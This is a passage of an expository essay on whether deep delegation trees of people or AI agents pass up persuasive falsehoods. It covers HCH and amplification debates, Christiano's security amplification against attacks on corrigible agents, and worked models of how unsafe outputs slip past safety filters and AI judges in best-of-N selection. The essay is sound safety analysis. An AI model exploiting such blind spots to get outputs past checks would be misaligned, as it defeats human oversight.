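# Selection of persuasive but false messages in deep delegation trees

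## What a delegation tree is and how messages change on the way up

A delegation tree is a way of answering a question that is too large for one person or one AI model. Whoever gets the question splits it into sub-questions and hands these to others, who may split them again. The answers go back up the tree, and at each step someone combines several reports into one. Companies, ministries and scientific review panels have long worked this way, and AI developers now build research systems that do the same.

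The person at the top of a delegation tree reads perhaps a page of text, and other people (or models) have decided what is on it. If they choose the claims they find convincing, those claims will often be true. But some false claims are convincing too, and a small preference for them could compound if every layer shares it. A tree with many layers might then give worse answers than a tree with few, even if everyone in it is honest. This worry comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, but it applies to human readers too.

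### A drug-safety question in three layers

In an invented example, a hospital committee wants to know whether a new blood-pressure drug harms the liver. The chair cannot read all the evidence, so she splits the question into three: what the clinical trials found, what has happened to patients since doctors began prescribing the drug, and what laboratory studies show. She gives each sub-question to a section reader, who splits it again and gives three junior readers one document each. Each of the nine junior readers writes a paragraph, each section reader turns three of these paragraphs into one, and the chair turns the section readers' three paragraphs into an answer.

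Each of these thirteen people is a node. The chair is the root, the node that asks the top question and gets the final answer. The junior readers are leaves, because they answer without delegating further. A node that delegates work is the parent of the nodes that report back to it, and they are its children. Branching is the number of reports each parent receives, here three. A hop is the passing of a message from one node to the next. Depth is the number of layers below the root, here two, which is also the number of hops a leaf's finding takes to reach the root.

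A full tree with branching *b* and depth *d* has *b^d* leaves. With one more layer of delegation, the committee could cover 27 documents and the chair would still read only three paragraphs. But as depth increases, the root receives less text relative to what the leaves wrote. If every report has the same length, the root receives *b* reports for the *b^d* that the leaves wrote, a fraction of 1/*b*^(*d*−1). With branching of three, that is a third of the leaves' text at depth two, a ninth at depth three and 1/81 at depth five.

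Three of the nine paragraphs will be enough for illustration:

- One leaf reads a trial in which liver enzymes, a warning sign of strain on the liver, rose in 14 of 600 patients on the drug and 2 of 600 on a placebo, then returned to normal when patients stopped taking it. She writes that the drug probably raises liver enzymes in about one patient in fifty, reversibly.
- Another leaf reads a registry of 40,000 patients and writes that liver failure was probably no more common among them than among other patients, though the registry may have missed some cases.
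- A third has a doctor's account of a healthy man of 44 whose liver failed eleven days after his first tablet. The doctor blamed the drug, and the leaf reports in good faith that the drug caused the failure. In fact the man had viral hepatitis, for which nobody had tested him, and the drug does not cause liver failure at all.

The registry and the doctor's account go to the same section reader. The trial goes to a different one, so only the chair can compare it with the case of the man of 44.

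### Delegation in current AI systems

Language models now work in trees of this kind. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, and a subagent is an agent that another agent starts. Agents usually delegate because a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. A subagent can read fifty web pages in its own window and send back a paragraph. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five subagents in parallel and works from their condensed findings. In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the main agent sees a subagent's final report but none of the searching behind it, and the subagent sees only the brief it received. Both of these trees are one layer deep. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes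 a model trained to delegate to fresh copies of itself, which can start copies of their own. The result resembles HCH ("Humans consulting HCH"), Paul Christiano's idealized tree of a person who consults copies of himself. On web-research questions, the model's trees went about three layers deep on average when a single agent could also answer the question, and about four when only the tree could.

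Depth and branching are often settings in such software. *Hermes* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator set how many subagents an agent may start at each step and how many layers down delegation may go. Agents at the bottom layer have to do their own reasoning. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, gives defaults of three layers below the main conversation and twenty subagents at once. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists up to 300 simultaneous subagents, which makes a very wide tree if they all report to one parent. Deep trees are still less common. *WebSwarm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that grows a "recursive delegation tree" and reports that existing systems usually split a task only at the root.

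The hospital committee is an imperfect stand-in for these systems because often every node is the same model. Thirteen people will differ in what they find convincing, and one may distrust a dramatic story that sways another. Copies of one model probably agree much more, so a claim that convinces a leaf has a good chance of convincing its parent and grandparent too.

The other feature is the kind of output the leaves send up. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor arranges planner and worker agents in a tree with the overall goal at the root. The workers produce code, which anyone can run to see whether it passes a test, but a reader can't check a paragraph about a drug that way.

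### Loss, drift and selection

A finding can change on its way from leaf to root through three processes, which people tend to lump together as "distortion".

Loss is information that disappears at a hop. In the example, the section reader for trials leaves out that the patients' enzymes returned to normal. Some loss is unavoidable when three paragraphs become one, and Anthropic's engineers call the information loss in their research system a "game of telephone". Loss can mislead, as it does in the example, but if it removes true and false claims at the same rate, it doesn't change the proportion that are false. Suppose one in three claims is false at the leaves and each hop deletes half of all claims at random. After two hops, a quarter of the claims remain, and on average one in three of them is still false.

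Drift is the gradual change of a message toward what its carriers expect or habitually write. The section reader turns the leaf's "probably raises liver enzymes in about one patient in fifty" into "raises liver enzymes in some patients", and the chair turns that into "is hard on the liver". "Probably" was a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, and it was lost at the first hop. Unlike random copying errors, drift has a direction. Messages that start out different may even end up in the same form, called an attractor. For example, the mild enzyme finding could be exaggerated, and the story of the man whose liver failed toned down, until both become the stock phrase "carries a risk of liver damage".

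Selection is the choice of some messages over others when several compete to be passed on. The section reader for patients has the registry finding and the doctor's account of the man of 44, but has room for only one. She passes on the doctor's account unaltered. The registry finding is lost, but she would have passed it on if it had arrived without the doctor's account. Under selection, what happens to a message depends on which other messages it competes with.

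This is why only selection needs competing messages. A reader with only one report can still forget half of it or reword the rest, but she needs at least two reports to choose between them.

How much competition a tree contains depends on how its parents divide the work. Children given the same question produce rival answers, whereas a parent that gives each child a different piece can in principle keep everything. The system of Song and colleagues does both. In its "wide" mode, each child looks up similar facts about a different item and the parent merges the results, so there is little competition. In its "deep" mode, some subagents propose candidate answers and others check them against the question's constraints, and candidates are kept or rejected depending on those checks. Even a clean division of labour leaves some competition because space is limited. The trial and the doctor's account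 answer different sub-questions, but they still compete when the chair has to put her answer in one sentence.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a very explicit case of selection. Before a parent delegates a subtask, it writes a list of success criteria with weights that add up to one. After the child finishes, a separate call to the same model marks the result from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the weighted sum is the score. A child that did not complete its subtask scores zero. When the system searches among several candidate solutions to a subtask, it sends the highest-scoring one up, and it repeats this at successive nodes up to the root. Most parents, human or machine, have no such scoring system, but a section reader who picks the finding that "seems most important" makes a similar selection by intuition.

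A tree with a branching of one is a transmission chain, as in the telephone game, where each participant sees only the previous participant's version and passes on her own. Chains show loss and drift well. Participants cannot select between whole reports, since nobody ever holds two, but they can select among the claims within a report. Suppose a chain begins with a single page that contains the enzyme figures, the registry result and the story of the man of 44, and each participant retells it in fewer words, so some claims may be left out. If the man's story is still there after five retellings and the registry result is gone, participants have favoured the story over the registry result. A chain can therefore show which claims people or models prefer to keep, but not what a parent does with several complete reports from different children, which is the usual situation in a delegation tree.

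### Persuasive and accurate

A message is persuasive to the extent that the people or models who receive it tend to accept it and pass it on. It is accurate to the extent that it matches the facts. The worry about delegation trees is that a message can be persuasive without being accurate, but the two properties often go together. A reader with medical training rightly finds a placebo-controlled trial more convincing than an anecdote. People learn to trust figures, named sources and careful methods largely because these do tend to come with true claims. If readers always found a report convincing in proportion to the evidence for it, selection would make deeper trees more reliable, because each added layer would remove more errors.

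A parent agent judges a subagent's report by its text. Lan and colleagues note that in their system, if the report cites no sources, the main agent cannot tell a well-supported conclusion from a hallucination (a statement the model has made up). Both are written in confident prose. Outward signs of quality can also mislead. Human testers of Anthropic's research system noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose websites built to rank high in search results over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers. High-ranking pages are usually more useful, so the choice presumably looked reasonable to the agents. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped.

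The same gap can appear in a formal score. Lyu and colleagues stress that their criteria help only when they match real success at the subtask, and that a model not trained to write such criteria produces ones that don't. They therefore train the model by rewarding criteria that rank verified successes above verified failures, which requires an outside check on which attempts succeeded. The hospital committee would have to find out, for a good number of past reports, whether each was true.

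### The question in testable form

The testable question is whether the share of messages that are persuasive but false rises as reports pass up through more layers, and under what conditions. An investigator would need leaf reports that she already knows to be true or false, and a measure of each report's persuasiveness that isn't just based on which reports get selected. She could then count the persuasive falsehoods at each layer. If their share stayed flat or fell on the way up, that would count against the worry.

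Persuasive falsehoods can become a larger share of errors on the way up the tree without becoming a larger share of all messages. Suppose 20 of every 100 leaf reports are false, and 5 of those are persuasive. Higher up, readers have thrown out nearly all the clumsy errors, so only 6 of every 100 reports are false, but 5 of those are persuasive. Persuasive falsehoods have grown from a quarter of errors to five sixths, while remaining 5% of all reports. The reports as a whole are far more reliable, though the remaining errors are much harder to spot. Someone who looked only at the errors would conclude that the tree creates persuasive falsehoods, when it has only failed to remove them.

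Either selection or drift could cause a real rise. If the chair turns "probably raises liver enzymes" into "destroys the liver", a persuasive falsehood that no leaf wrote appears at the top through drift. The investigator can separate the two causes by changing how parents forward reports. If parents must forward reports word for word, they can still select reports but can't reword them, which removes drift. Making them choose those reports at random also removes selection and leaves only random loss. Selection is the cause of a rise that persists under the word-for-word rule but disappears when reports are also chosen at random.

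So far, four conditions seem likely to affect the selection of persuasive but false messages: how many rival reports each parent sees, how closely persuasiveness follows accuracy in the subject, whether the readers share tastes, and whether any of them can check a claim against something other than another report. In the hospital case, one phone call asking whether anyone had tested the 44-year-old man for hepatitis would have been enough to check.

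## The argument that honest delegation trees favour persuasive errors

The argument comes from a dispute about HCH, Christiano's idealized delegation tree, in which every node is a copy of the same person and wants what the root wants. In a real organisation, a bad report may reach the top because of selection, but also because of office politics or someone's wish for promotion. Neither exists in HCH, so if persuasive falsehoods still became more common as reports moved up the tree, dishonesty could not explain it.

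### How HCH works

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines that Hugh has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano, who first published the idea in 2016, called it the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment".

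One reader asked how the delegation ever stops, since nobody does any work if each Hugh passes on his question unchanged. Another reader suggested a rule that makes it stop, which is that Hugh answers whatever he can and splits up the rest. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture using three smaller results, and ask for a proof of each. A copy who gets one of these may need smaller results again. Sooner or later a copy gets a question he can answer alone, which makes him a leaf, and the copies then pass their proofs back up the tree.

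A reader asked Christiano what a ten-level tree could do if each Hugh had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes and does three million years of work in total, but each Hugh has only a day to understand anything. The reader was doubtful, since a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

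A developer could train a model to approximate a billion copies of Hugh. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a method called imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the developer trains the model to imitate their joint answers. At first, the model learns to answer as the person would alone. The person can then give better answers by sending sub-questions to the model, and the model learns to produce those better answers directly. Each round adds about one layer to the tree that the model imitates, and with unlimited data, model size and training time the result would be HCH. A deep tree would therefore take relatively few rounds. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, noted that 100 rounds with two sub-questions per node would approximate a tree of 2^100 agents, or roughly 10^30.

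Imitative amplification is meant to be a safe way to get answers that no single person could give. A model that imitates one person can't be expected to answer questions that are beyond that person. A model trained to win people's approval might answer them, but it might also learn to win approval by misleading people. In imitative amplification, the model only imitates people at work. Hubinger argues that because the tree consists entirely of humans, and developers can control what those humans do, all the optimization in it should come from the humans "and not from memetic selection, for example". Memetic selection is selection by memetic fitness, which is how likely readers are to pass a message on, whether or not it is true.

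### An urgent message from deep in the tree

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that memetic selection would happen anyway. In August 2022 he published a deliberately one-sided attack on HCH and related proposals, mostly about how badly people divide up intellectual work. He cites a relay experiment by Ought, a research organisation, in which participants each spent a few minutes on a programming puzzle and then handed a shared document to the next person. By one participant's account, progress mostly did not accumulate, and eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the puzzle alone. This is evidence that trees can fail because progress is lost between participants, but not that false claims do better in them than true ones.

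The argument about persuasive falsehoods came up in the comments, when Wei Dai, who also has doubts about HCH but thought Wentworth overconfident, asked for an example. Wentworth's answer goes like this:

1. Some node far down the tree ignores its question and reports instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument for X.
2. If this happens at all often, an exponentially large tree will contain many such messages. Even at one node in a million, Christiano's ten-level tree would contain about a thousand.
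3. The messages meet on their way up, and each parent has to choose which to pass on.
4. Parents pass on the messages with the highest memetic fitness, which need not be the true ones, so the root receives the winner of an enormous contest.

Suppose that one junior reader on the hospital committee sets aside her laboratory study and writes that the chair must hear at once that the manufacturer has hidden several deaths. She believes it and gives three plausible reasons. Her section reader can't check the claim. If he leaves it out and it is true, patients may die, whereas if he passes it on and it is false, he has wasted a few lines of the chair's attention. He may also feel that a message meant for the chair isn't his to stop. With nine junior readers, the chair gets whatever alarm one of them happened to raise, but with a billion, she gets the alarm that was passed up in preference to all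 the others.

Wentworth's example is more unusual than it needs to be. The doctor's account of the man of 44 was a dutiful answer to the question, and it still displaced the registry finding. Selection only requires that false reports differ in how convincing they are. An urgent message to the root is an extreme case because it gives each parent a reason to forward it that is unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

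The argument works only if parents' choices respond to something other than truth, and do so in much the same direction at every layer. If one parent prefers alarming reports and the next prefers dull ones, a false alarm gains nothing overall.

Wentworth says the messages that reach the root could be "very-highly-optimized memes". This may be too strong for a tree in which parents forward reports word for word. Such a tree can pick the most persuasive message that any leaf wrote, but it can't produce a more persuasive one because, unlike evolution, it doesn't create new variants of the messages it selects. Parents who reword reports could make a message more persuasive at each level.

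A reader of Christiano's essay had raised the related possibility of a "universal answer" that persuades any Hugh who reads it to return the same answer. Christiano agreed that if chains of questions never end, HCH has more than one solution, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. In a finite tree the leaves consult nobody, so a universal answer would have to start with a leaf that happened to write it. It would then be a version of Wentworth's urgent message with the highest possible fitness, because every Hugh who read it would pass it on.

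### Unconscious economics

Wentworth argues that all this can happen among people who are trying their best. He draws on *Unconscious Economics*, an essay about how incentives work. People may chase a reward deliberately, or they may drift without noticing towards whatever earned it last time. A reward can also change who succeeds, even if no individual changes their behaviour. If a video site pays by the view, people who naturally write slightly sensational titles will get more views and, over time, more influence. Similarly, when salespeople work on commission, the more ruthless ones sell more and rise to positions where they choose the firm's policies. They may then choose ruthless policies that they sincerely consider reasonable.

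All the nodes in HCH are the same person, so incentives can't favour some people over others, and Wentworth applies the idea to messages instead. Reports compete for space in the parent's answer as videos compete for views, and the sensational ones may win even if no leaf tried to be sensational and no parent wanted to be misled. The parallel holds in that neither kind of selection requires intent. But *Unconscious Economics* offers illustrations rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be among careful readers. Sensational titles also win because viewers want entertainment, while a parent in a delegation tree is at least looking for the truth.

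### Would copies of one person do better?

Dai objected that the failures of human institutions are poor evidence about HCH. Economists' theories of why markets and firms work badly assume that the participants have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the predicted inefficiency goes away, and it is hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist at all. The copies of one person in HCH share the same values. They are also nearly free, whereas real organisations have to limit how much they spend on people to coordinate everyone else's work.

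Wentworth answered partly from experience. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who seemed to share a goal and weren't trying to grab credit, yet they still had coordination problems. Another participant described a house whose residents spent hours each week of the early pandemic negotiating what they could do, until they agreed that each person would pay the house for the infection risk they took on. The residents had trusted one another's honesty throughout, and the price helped because they no longer had to work out how much each outing mattered to someone else. Dai conceded that honest people face such difficulties but doubted that these would matter much to a tree with unlimited free labour.

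These cases are about how hard coordination is, but a tree could be very hard to coordinate without favouring falsehoods. Another of Wentworth's replies is more relevant. He says that even people with no wish to deceive tend by reflex to hold back evidence against their own answers, to avoid tests that might refute them, and to blame somebody else's sub-question when an answer turns out wrong. Suppose the junior reader with the doctor's account noticed that it mentions no hepatitis test, but left this out because it seemed a quibble. Her paragraph would be more convincing, and therefore more likely to reach the chair, than a colleague's that kept such a caveat, so the tree would favour concealment that nobody planned.

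Dai's objection takes away much of Wentworth's evidence. Ministries and companies fail for many reasons, so nobody can tell from their record how strong message selection is. But the objection doesn't rule out the mechanism, because copies of Hugh who want the same things can still share a weakness for a certain kind of story.

Shah was more hopeful than Wentworth. He expected identical agents to have less politics, and he said that because one model fills every position, developers could design an elaborate working procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said people ought to test it on humans. On selection itself, Shah thought unconscious economics could become a major problem, but he knew of no great real-world evidence that it alone would make teams of agents not worthwhile.

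One commenter suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because it has so little contact with the outside world. In the basic version, the copies read, think and write but never run experiments. The commenter asked whether Wentworth would still expect disaster if each node worked in a science laboratory and could test a good share of the sub-questions. Wentworth said that he would be much more optimistic if the nodes could run experiments. He also thought that copies of himself would probably resist memetic selection because they would be watching for it, though he wasn't confident of this and was much more pessimistic about most other people. He cautioned against trusting his own intuition here, because most people probably believe that an organisation made of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

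This concession greatly narrows the argument, which originally seemed to apply to any sufficiently large tree but now applies only to trees whose nodes can't check claims and aren't on guard. Being on guard may also help less than it seems. A section reader who has learned to distrust urgent appeals to the chair will reject them, so the falsehoods that get past her will be those that look like sober findings. Her caution helps if sober-looking reports are more often true. Testing a claim by experiment is different because the result doesn't depend on how the report reads.

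### Christiano's two remedies

Christiano himself describes this danger in an essay on *universality and security amplification*, where he asks whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. By corrigible he means roughly cooperative. A corrigible agent is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and helps others notice and correct mistakes. The group could fail to be corrigible, for example, by applying "selection pressure to patterns and behaviors propagating through the group" until some pattern acts like an agent with its own aims. He thinks two techniques, reliability amplification and security amplification, can probably deal with this.

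Reliability amplification is meant for random failures. If an answer depends on ten copies, each with a 1% chance of failing, and a single failure makes the answer bad, the answer will be bad almost 10% of the time. Christiano proposes giving each decision to three copies, which discuss it, make a proposal each and vote. With a 1% failure rate, two of the three fail only about three times in 10,000. One fails about 3% of the time, and the result then depends on whether the two sound copies can recognise a sound proposal. If they always can, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, but if they can only guess, it stays at about 1%. The scheme also assumes that a bad copy isn't much cleverer than the good ones, and that sound copies with different plans can agree on one.

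Redundancy relies mainly on the copies failing independently. Christiano points out that if a clever argument would persuade one copy of him to sabotage the work, it would persuade ten copies too. Similarly, three section readers with identical tastes will all choose the same persuasive falsehood, such as the story of the 44-year-old man. Redundancy could still help against a rare message that a single leaf happened to write, since a second tree working on the same question would probably not contain it.

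Christiano proposes security amplification to address failures caused by the input. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, and he aims for a group of agents that is harder to attack than any of its members. The members achieve this by breaking a difficult input into pieces and handling each piece separately, so that none of them sees the whole input.

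He needs a measure of complexity to say when this would work. Let µ(*Q*) be the probability that he would come up with *Q* if he picked questions at random and without malice. The complexity of *Q* is *k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*), so the less likely he is to think of a question, the more complex it is. "When did this happen?" comes up in many inquiries, so it is simpler than most of the questions it helps to answer. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and *k*⁰ the complexity of the basic questions that nobody can break down further. If *k*⁰ is lower than *k*ᴬ, the group can reduce any input to pieces too simple to contain an attack. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person, and groups built out of groups should be even harder to attack.

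The story of the man of 44 shows why this might help. Much of its force comes from being told whole. It can be split into two questions, how often livers fail in healthy men of that age and which tests he had. Neither question is gripping, and answering the second exposes the error.

Christiano lists what he would have to establish:

- There is a procedure for breaking questions down and a suitable measure of complexity. He expects to replace the measure above with a better one.
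- Every question above the basic level breaks into strictly simpler ones. Some skills may not survive this. If no translator ever sees a whole sentence, translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may only be able to recommend a dictionary.
- The basic questions are safe. He proposes testing this by having people write questions in bulk and search them for attacks. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 random questions to contain none, and "pretty unsafe" with 10^30.
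- A group is corrigible as long as each of its members is.

The tree in Shah's example has about 10^30 nodes. The comparison is loose because the questions at those nodes would not be random draws in Christiano's sense, but repeated amplification does lead towards trees of that size.

Memetic selection casts doubt on the assumption that a group of corrigible members is itself corrigible. Christiano replies that both techniques work on groups as well as on individuals, but adds that the tools to analyse this are missing and that he finds the matter confusing. He later wrote that the general approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution, his specific procedure for splitting up inputs, can't work on its own.

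An ordinary mistake also differs from an attack. The section reader who forwards the doctor's account is honest, helpful and willing to take correction, so she is corrigible, but she is still wrong. Christiano considers arguments that convince people without giving them good reason to be convinced, and he hopes that readers would see through these by examining the reasoning one step at a time. But an argument might look sound at every step, and he is unsure whether it would then be fair to call it misleading. The hospital's case is simpler, because whether the drug harms the liver doesn't depend on how sound the argument looks.

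### Premises that observation can test

Part of Wentworth's argument is arithmetic. A large enough tree will contain many examples of anything that its nodes do at a fixed rate, and a preference that every layer shares will compound. Other parts are claims about how people and models behave, and they could turn out false:

- Readers choosing between reports favour some falsehoods over sound reports.
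- The preference persists from one layer to the next. It might fade, for example, if a claim becomes less convincing as it loses its details.
- Well-meaning people and models drop caveats and contrary evidence when they report upward, and their reports do better as a result. Wentworth offers this from general experience of people, and nobody in the exchange had measured it.
- Nodes that can check claims, or that know what to look out for, resist the effect. Wentworth and the commenter who raised grounding both expect experiments to help, so it would count against both of them if persuasive falsehoods spread just as well in a tree whose nodes ran tests.

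## How a small advantage grows with depth: a worked model

The effect of a shared preference for some falsehoods depends on how fast it compounds, and a small model is enough to work that out. The model is only an illustration, because its starting values are invented and real parents do more than pick one of the reports they receive.

Every parent in the model receives *b* reports and passes one of them up word for word. Each report is either sound, with weight 1, or a persuasive falsehood, with weight *w*. The chance that a parent chooses a report is its weight divided by the total weight of the reports she received. The persuasive advantage *w* is therefore how many times as likely she is to pass on a given falsehood as a given sound report. If *w* is 2 and she receives one falsehood and two sound reports, she picks the falsehood half the time.

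### Ten layers of selection

Let *p* be the share of falsehoods among the reports at one layer, and *p*′ the share one layer up. If each parent has very many children, they all see nearly the same mix, and

*p*′ = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

This is easier to follow as odds. Each layer multiplies the odds of falsehood, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *w*. Suppose 1% of leaf reports are persuasive falsehoods, so the odds start at 1 to 99. At *w* = 2, the odds after ten layers are 1,024 to 99, and the root's report has a 91% chance of being false. At *w* = 1.5, the odds reach about 58 to 99, a 37% chance. At *w* = 1.05, the chance rises only from 1% to 1.6%.

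Random loss, by contrast, would leave the share at 1% on average. If each hop randomly deletes 5% of claims, about 60% survive ten hops (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

With only two reports per parent, selection is much weaker. Both reports are false with probability *p*², and then a falsehood goes up whatever the parent prefers. One is false and one sound with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and then the falsehood wins with probability *w*/(1 + *w*). Together,

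*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*/(1 + *w*).

At *w* = 2, ten layers of this turn 1% into about 16%, compared with 91% for very many branches.

Branching matters because a falsehood gains only by displacing sound reports, and a parent with two reports has at most one to displace. Even an irresistible falsehood can't do better than double its share at each layer of such a tree. In general, while falsehoods are rare, each layer multiplies their share by about *bw*/(*w* + *b* − 1). At *w* = 2 that is 1.33 for two reports per parent, 1.5 for three and 1.8 for ten. The shares after ten layers, starting from 1%, are:

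| Reports per parent | *w* = 1.5 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 16% |
| 3 | 11% | 39% |
| 10 | 27% | 82% |
| Very many | 37% | 91% |

Ten layers is deeper than any AI system described so far. Gandhi and colleagues' model built trees three or four layers deep. With three reports per parent and *w* = 2, four layers raise the share of false reports from 1% to 5%, but most reports that reach the root would still be sound.

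If *w* is below 1, each layer shrinks the odds of falsehood. At *w* = 0.5 with very many branches, ten layers would cut a false share of 20% to about 0.02%. With any number of branches above one, whether falsehoods spread or die out depends on whether *w* is above or below 1. The number of branches affects only how fast this happens.

The argument about delegation trees therefore depends on whether some falsehoods have a *w* above 1, and how far above. For a rough sense of scale, *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento et al., 2014) traced short texts that Facebook users copied from their friends' status updates. Versions that contained certain phrases, such as "paste if you agree", had about 1.4 to 2.8 times as many copies on average as versions of the same text without them. These are totals after many hops, so the advantage at each hop was presumably smaller. People passing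 on a status update also have little reason to be careful, unlike the hospital committee's section readers.

### How good a check has to be

Now suppose each parent checks her reports before choosing, and the check catches a share *c* of the falsehoods. With very many branches, each layer multiplies the odds of falsehood by *w*(1 − *c*) instead of *w*. Falsehoods decline if this factor is below 1, so *c* must exceed 1 − 1/*w*. At *w* = 2 the check must catch more than half of the falsehoods, and at *w* = 1.5 more than a third. A check that catches 60% at *w* = 2 multiplies the odds by 0.8 at each layer, so over ten layers the share of falsehoods falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

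A mediocre check is therefore enough if every layer applies it. The check can be even weaker in narrow trees. With two reports per parent and *w* = 2, it only needs to catch just over a quarter of false reports.

But checks also reject sound reports. If a check wrongly rejects a share *r* of these, the multiplier becomes *w*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *r*). With *w* = 2 and *c* = 60%, a check that rejects a fifth of sound reports leaves the odds unchanged, and one that rejects more lets falsehoods grow again. Suppose the section reader for patients rejects every report that admits to a gap in its data. She might catch some bad reports, but she would also reject the registry finding, whose author admitted that the registry may have missed some cases.

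### A blind spot

The calculation above assumes every falsehood has the same chance of being caught at every layer. Suppose instead that a tenth of the persuasive falsehoods are invisible to every check, and that each check still catches 60% of the rest. Out of 100,000 leaf reports, 99,000 are sound, 900 are visible falsehoods and 100 are invisible ones. With *w* = 2 and very many branches, ten layers multiply the weight of the visible falsehoods by 0.8^10, to about 97, and that of the invisible ones by 2^10, to 102,400. The probability that the root's report is false is then about 51%, nearly all of it from the invisible falsehoods.

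Better checks of the same kind would not help. If they caught every visible falsehood, the figure would still be 51%.

An ordinary test of the checks would not have revealed the problem either. At the leaves, they catch 54% of all persuasive falsehoods, which is above the 50% threshold. A trial with a shallow tree would also look fine, because the share of falsehoods falls from 1% to 0.92% after one layer, is still just under 1% after two, and reaches only 1.3% after three. By then, most of the remaining falsehoods are ones that no check can detect.

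The same thing can happen in a single layer if it is wide enough. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a system that generates many candidate outputs, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining candidate that a second model scores highest. Suppose that one output in a hundred is unsafe, gets past the filter and outscores every safe output. The system returns such an output 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. Wachi et al. prove that this can happen even when the filter's average error is arbitrarily small, because the result depends on how highly the few errors score.

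Retrying doesn't help either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a model keeps writing programs until one passes an imperfect test, extra attempts can't reduce the chance that a wrong program passes.

A blind spot of a tenth may be too small for some tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers. Partial overlap between errors also makes joint failures more common. If a writer errs 10% of the time and a checker lets errors through 10% of the time, both fail together in 1% of cases when their failures are independent. When the correlation between the failures is 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, by a formula in Banu (2026), *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*.

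### When persuasive answers are also more accurate

Accurate answers are often more convincing than false ones, and in those cases selection should help. The analysis so far has instead assumed a class of falsehoods that readers prefer to accurate reports.

Let the persuasiveness and accuracy of reports follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 they are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the more persuasive report is always the more accurate. Suppose every parent ranks reports in the same way and always passes on the most persuasive one. The root then receives the most persuasive report that any leaf wrote. With three layers and ten reports per parent, this is the most persuasive of 1,000 reports, the same one that a single parent with 1,000 children would pick.

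The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. An answer that is *s* standard deviations above average in persuasiveness is on average ρ*s* above average in accuracy, so the most persuasive of 1,000 answers is about 3.2ρ above average in accuracy. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6 standard deviations, making it more accurate than roughly 95% of the answers. The most persuasive of ten answers would be only 0.8 standard deviations above average in accuracy, and the most persuasive of a million would be 2.4 above. Larger trees give more accurate answers under these assumptions, but accuracy rises slowly with size.

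This is consistent with the first calculation, because persuasiveness can track accuracy in general but not for a few reports. Suppose that 80% of leaf reports are sound, 19% are clumsy falsehoods with a weight of 0.5, and 1% are persuasive falsehoods with a weight of 2. The average falsehood is then much less persuasive than a sound report. With very many branches, the total share of falsehoods falls from 20% to 13% after one layer and 10% after two, as parents filter out the clumsy ones. It then rises to 11% after three layers, 18% after four and 29% after five. An organisation that added a layer, saw its reports improve, and kept adding layers would eventually make them worse.

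Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same rise and fall when the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few candidates the higher average decides the contest, and with very many, the top scores come from the group with the wider spread. The change happens at roughly

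*n** = exp(*g*²/2*s*²)

candidates, where *g* is the gap between the two averages and *s* is the difference between the two standard deviations. Take the standard deviation for right answers as the unit, and let the gap also be one unit. If the spread for wrong answers is 25% wider, the change comes at around 3,000 candidates, and if it is 50% wider, at around seven. The formula is an approximation for large numbers, so the seven shouldn't be taken literally, but clearly a modest difference in spread matters a great deal.

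### Heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution and much more common in a heavy-tailed one. Among normal draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. In a heavy-tailed distribution where the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*², for example, 64% of the draws above four also exceed five.

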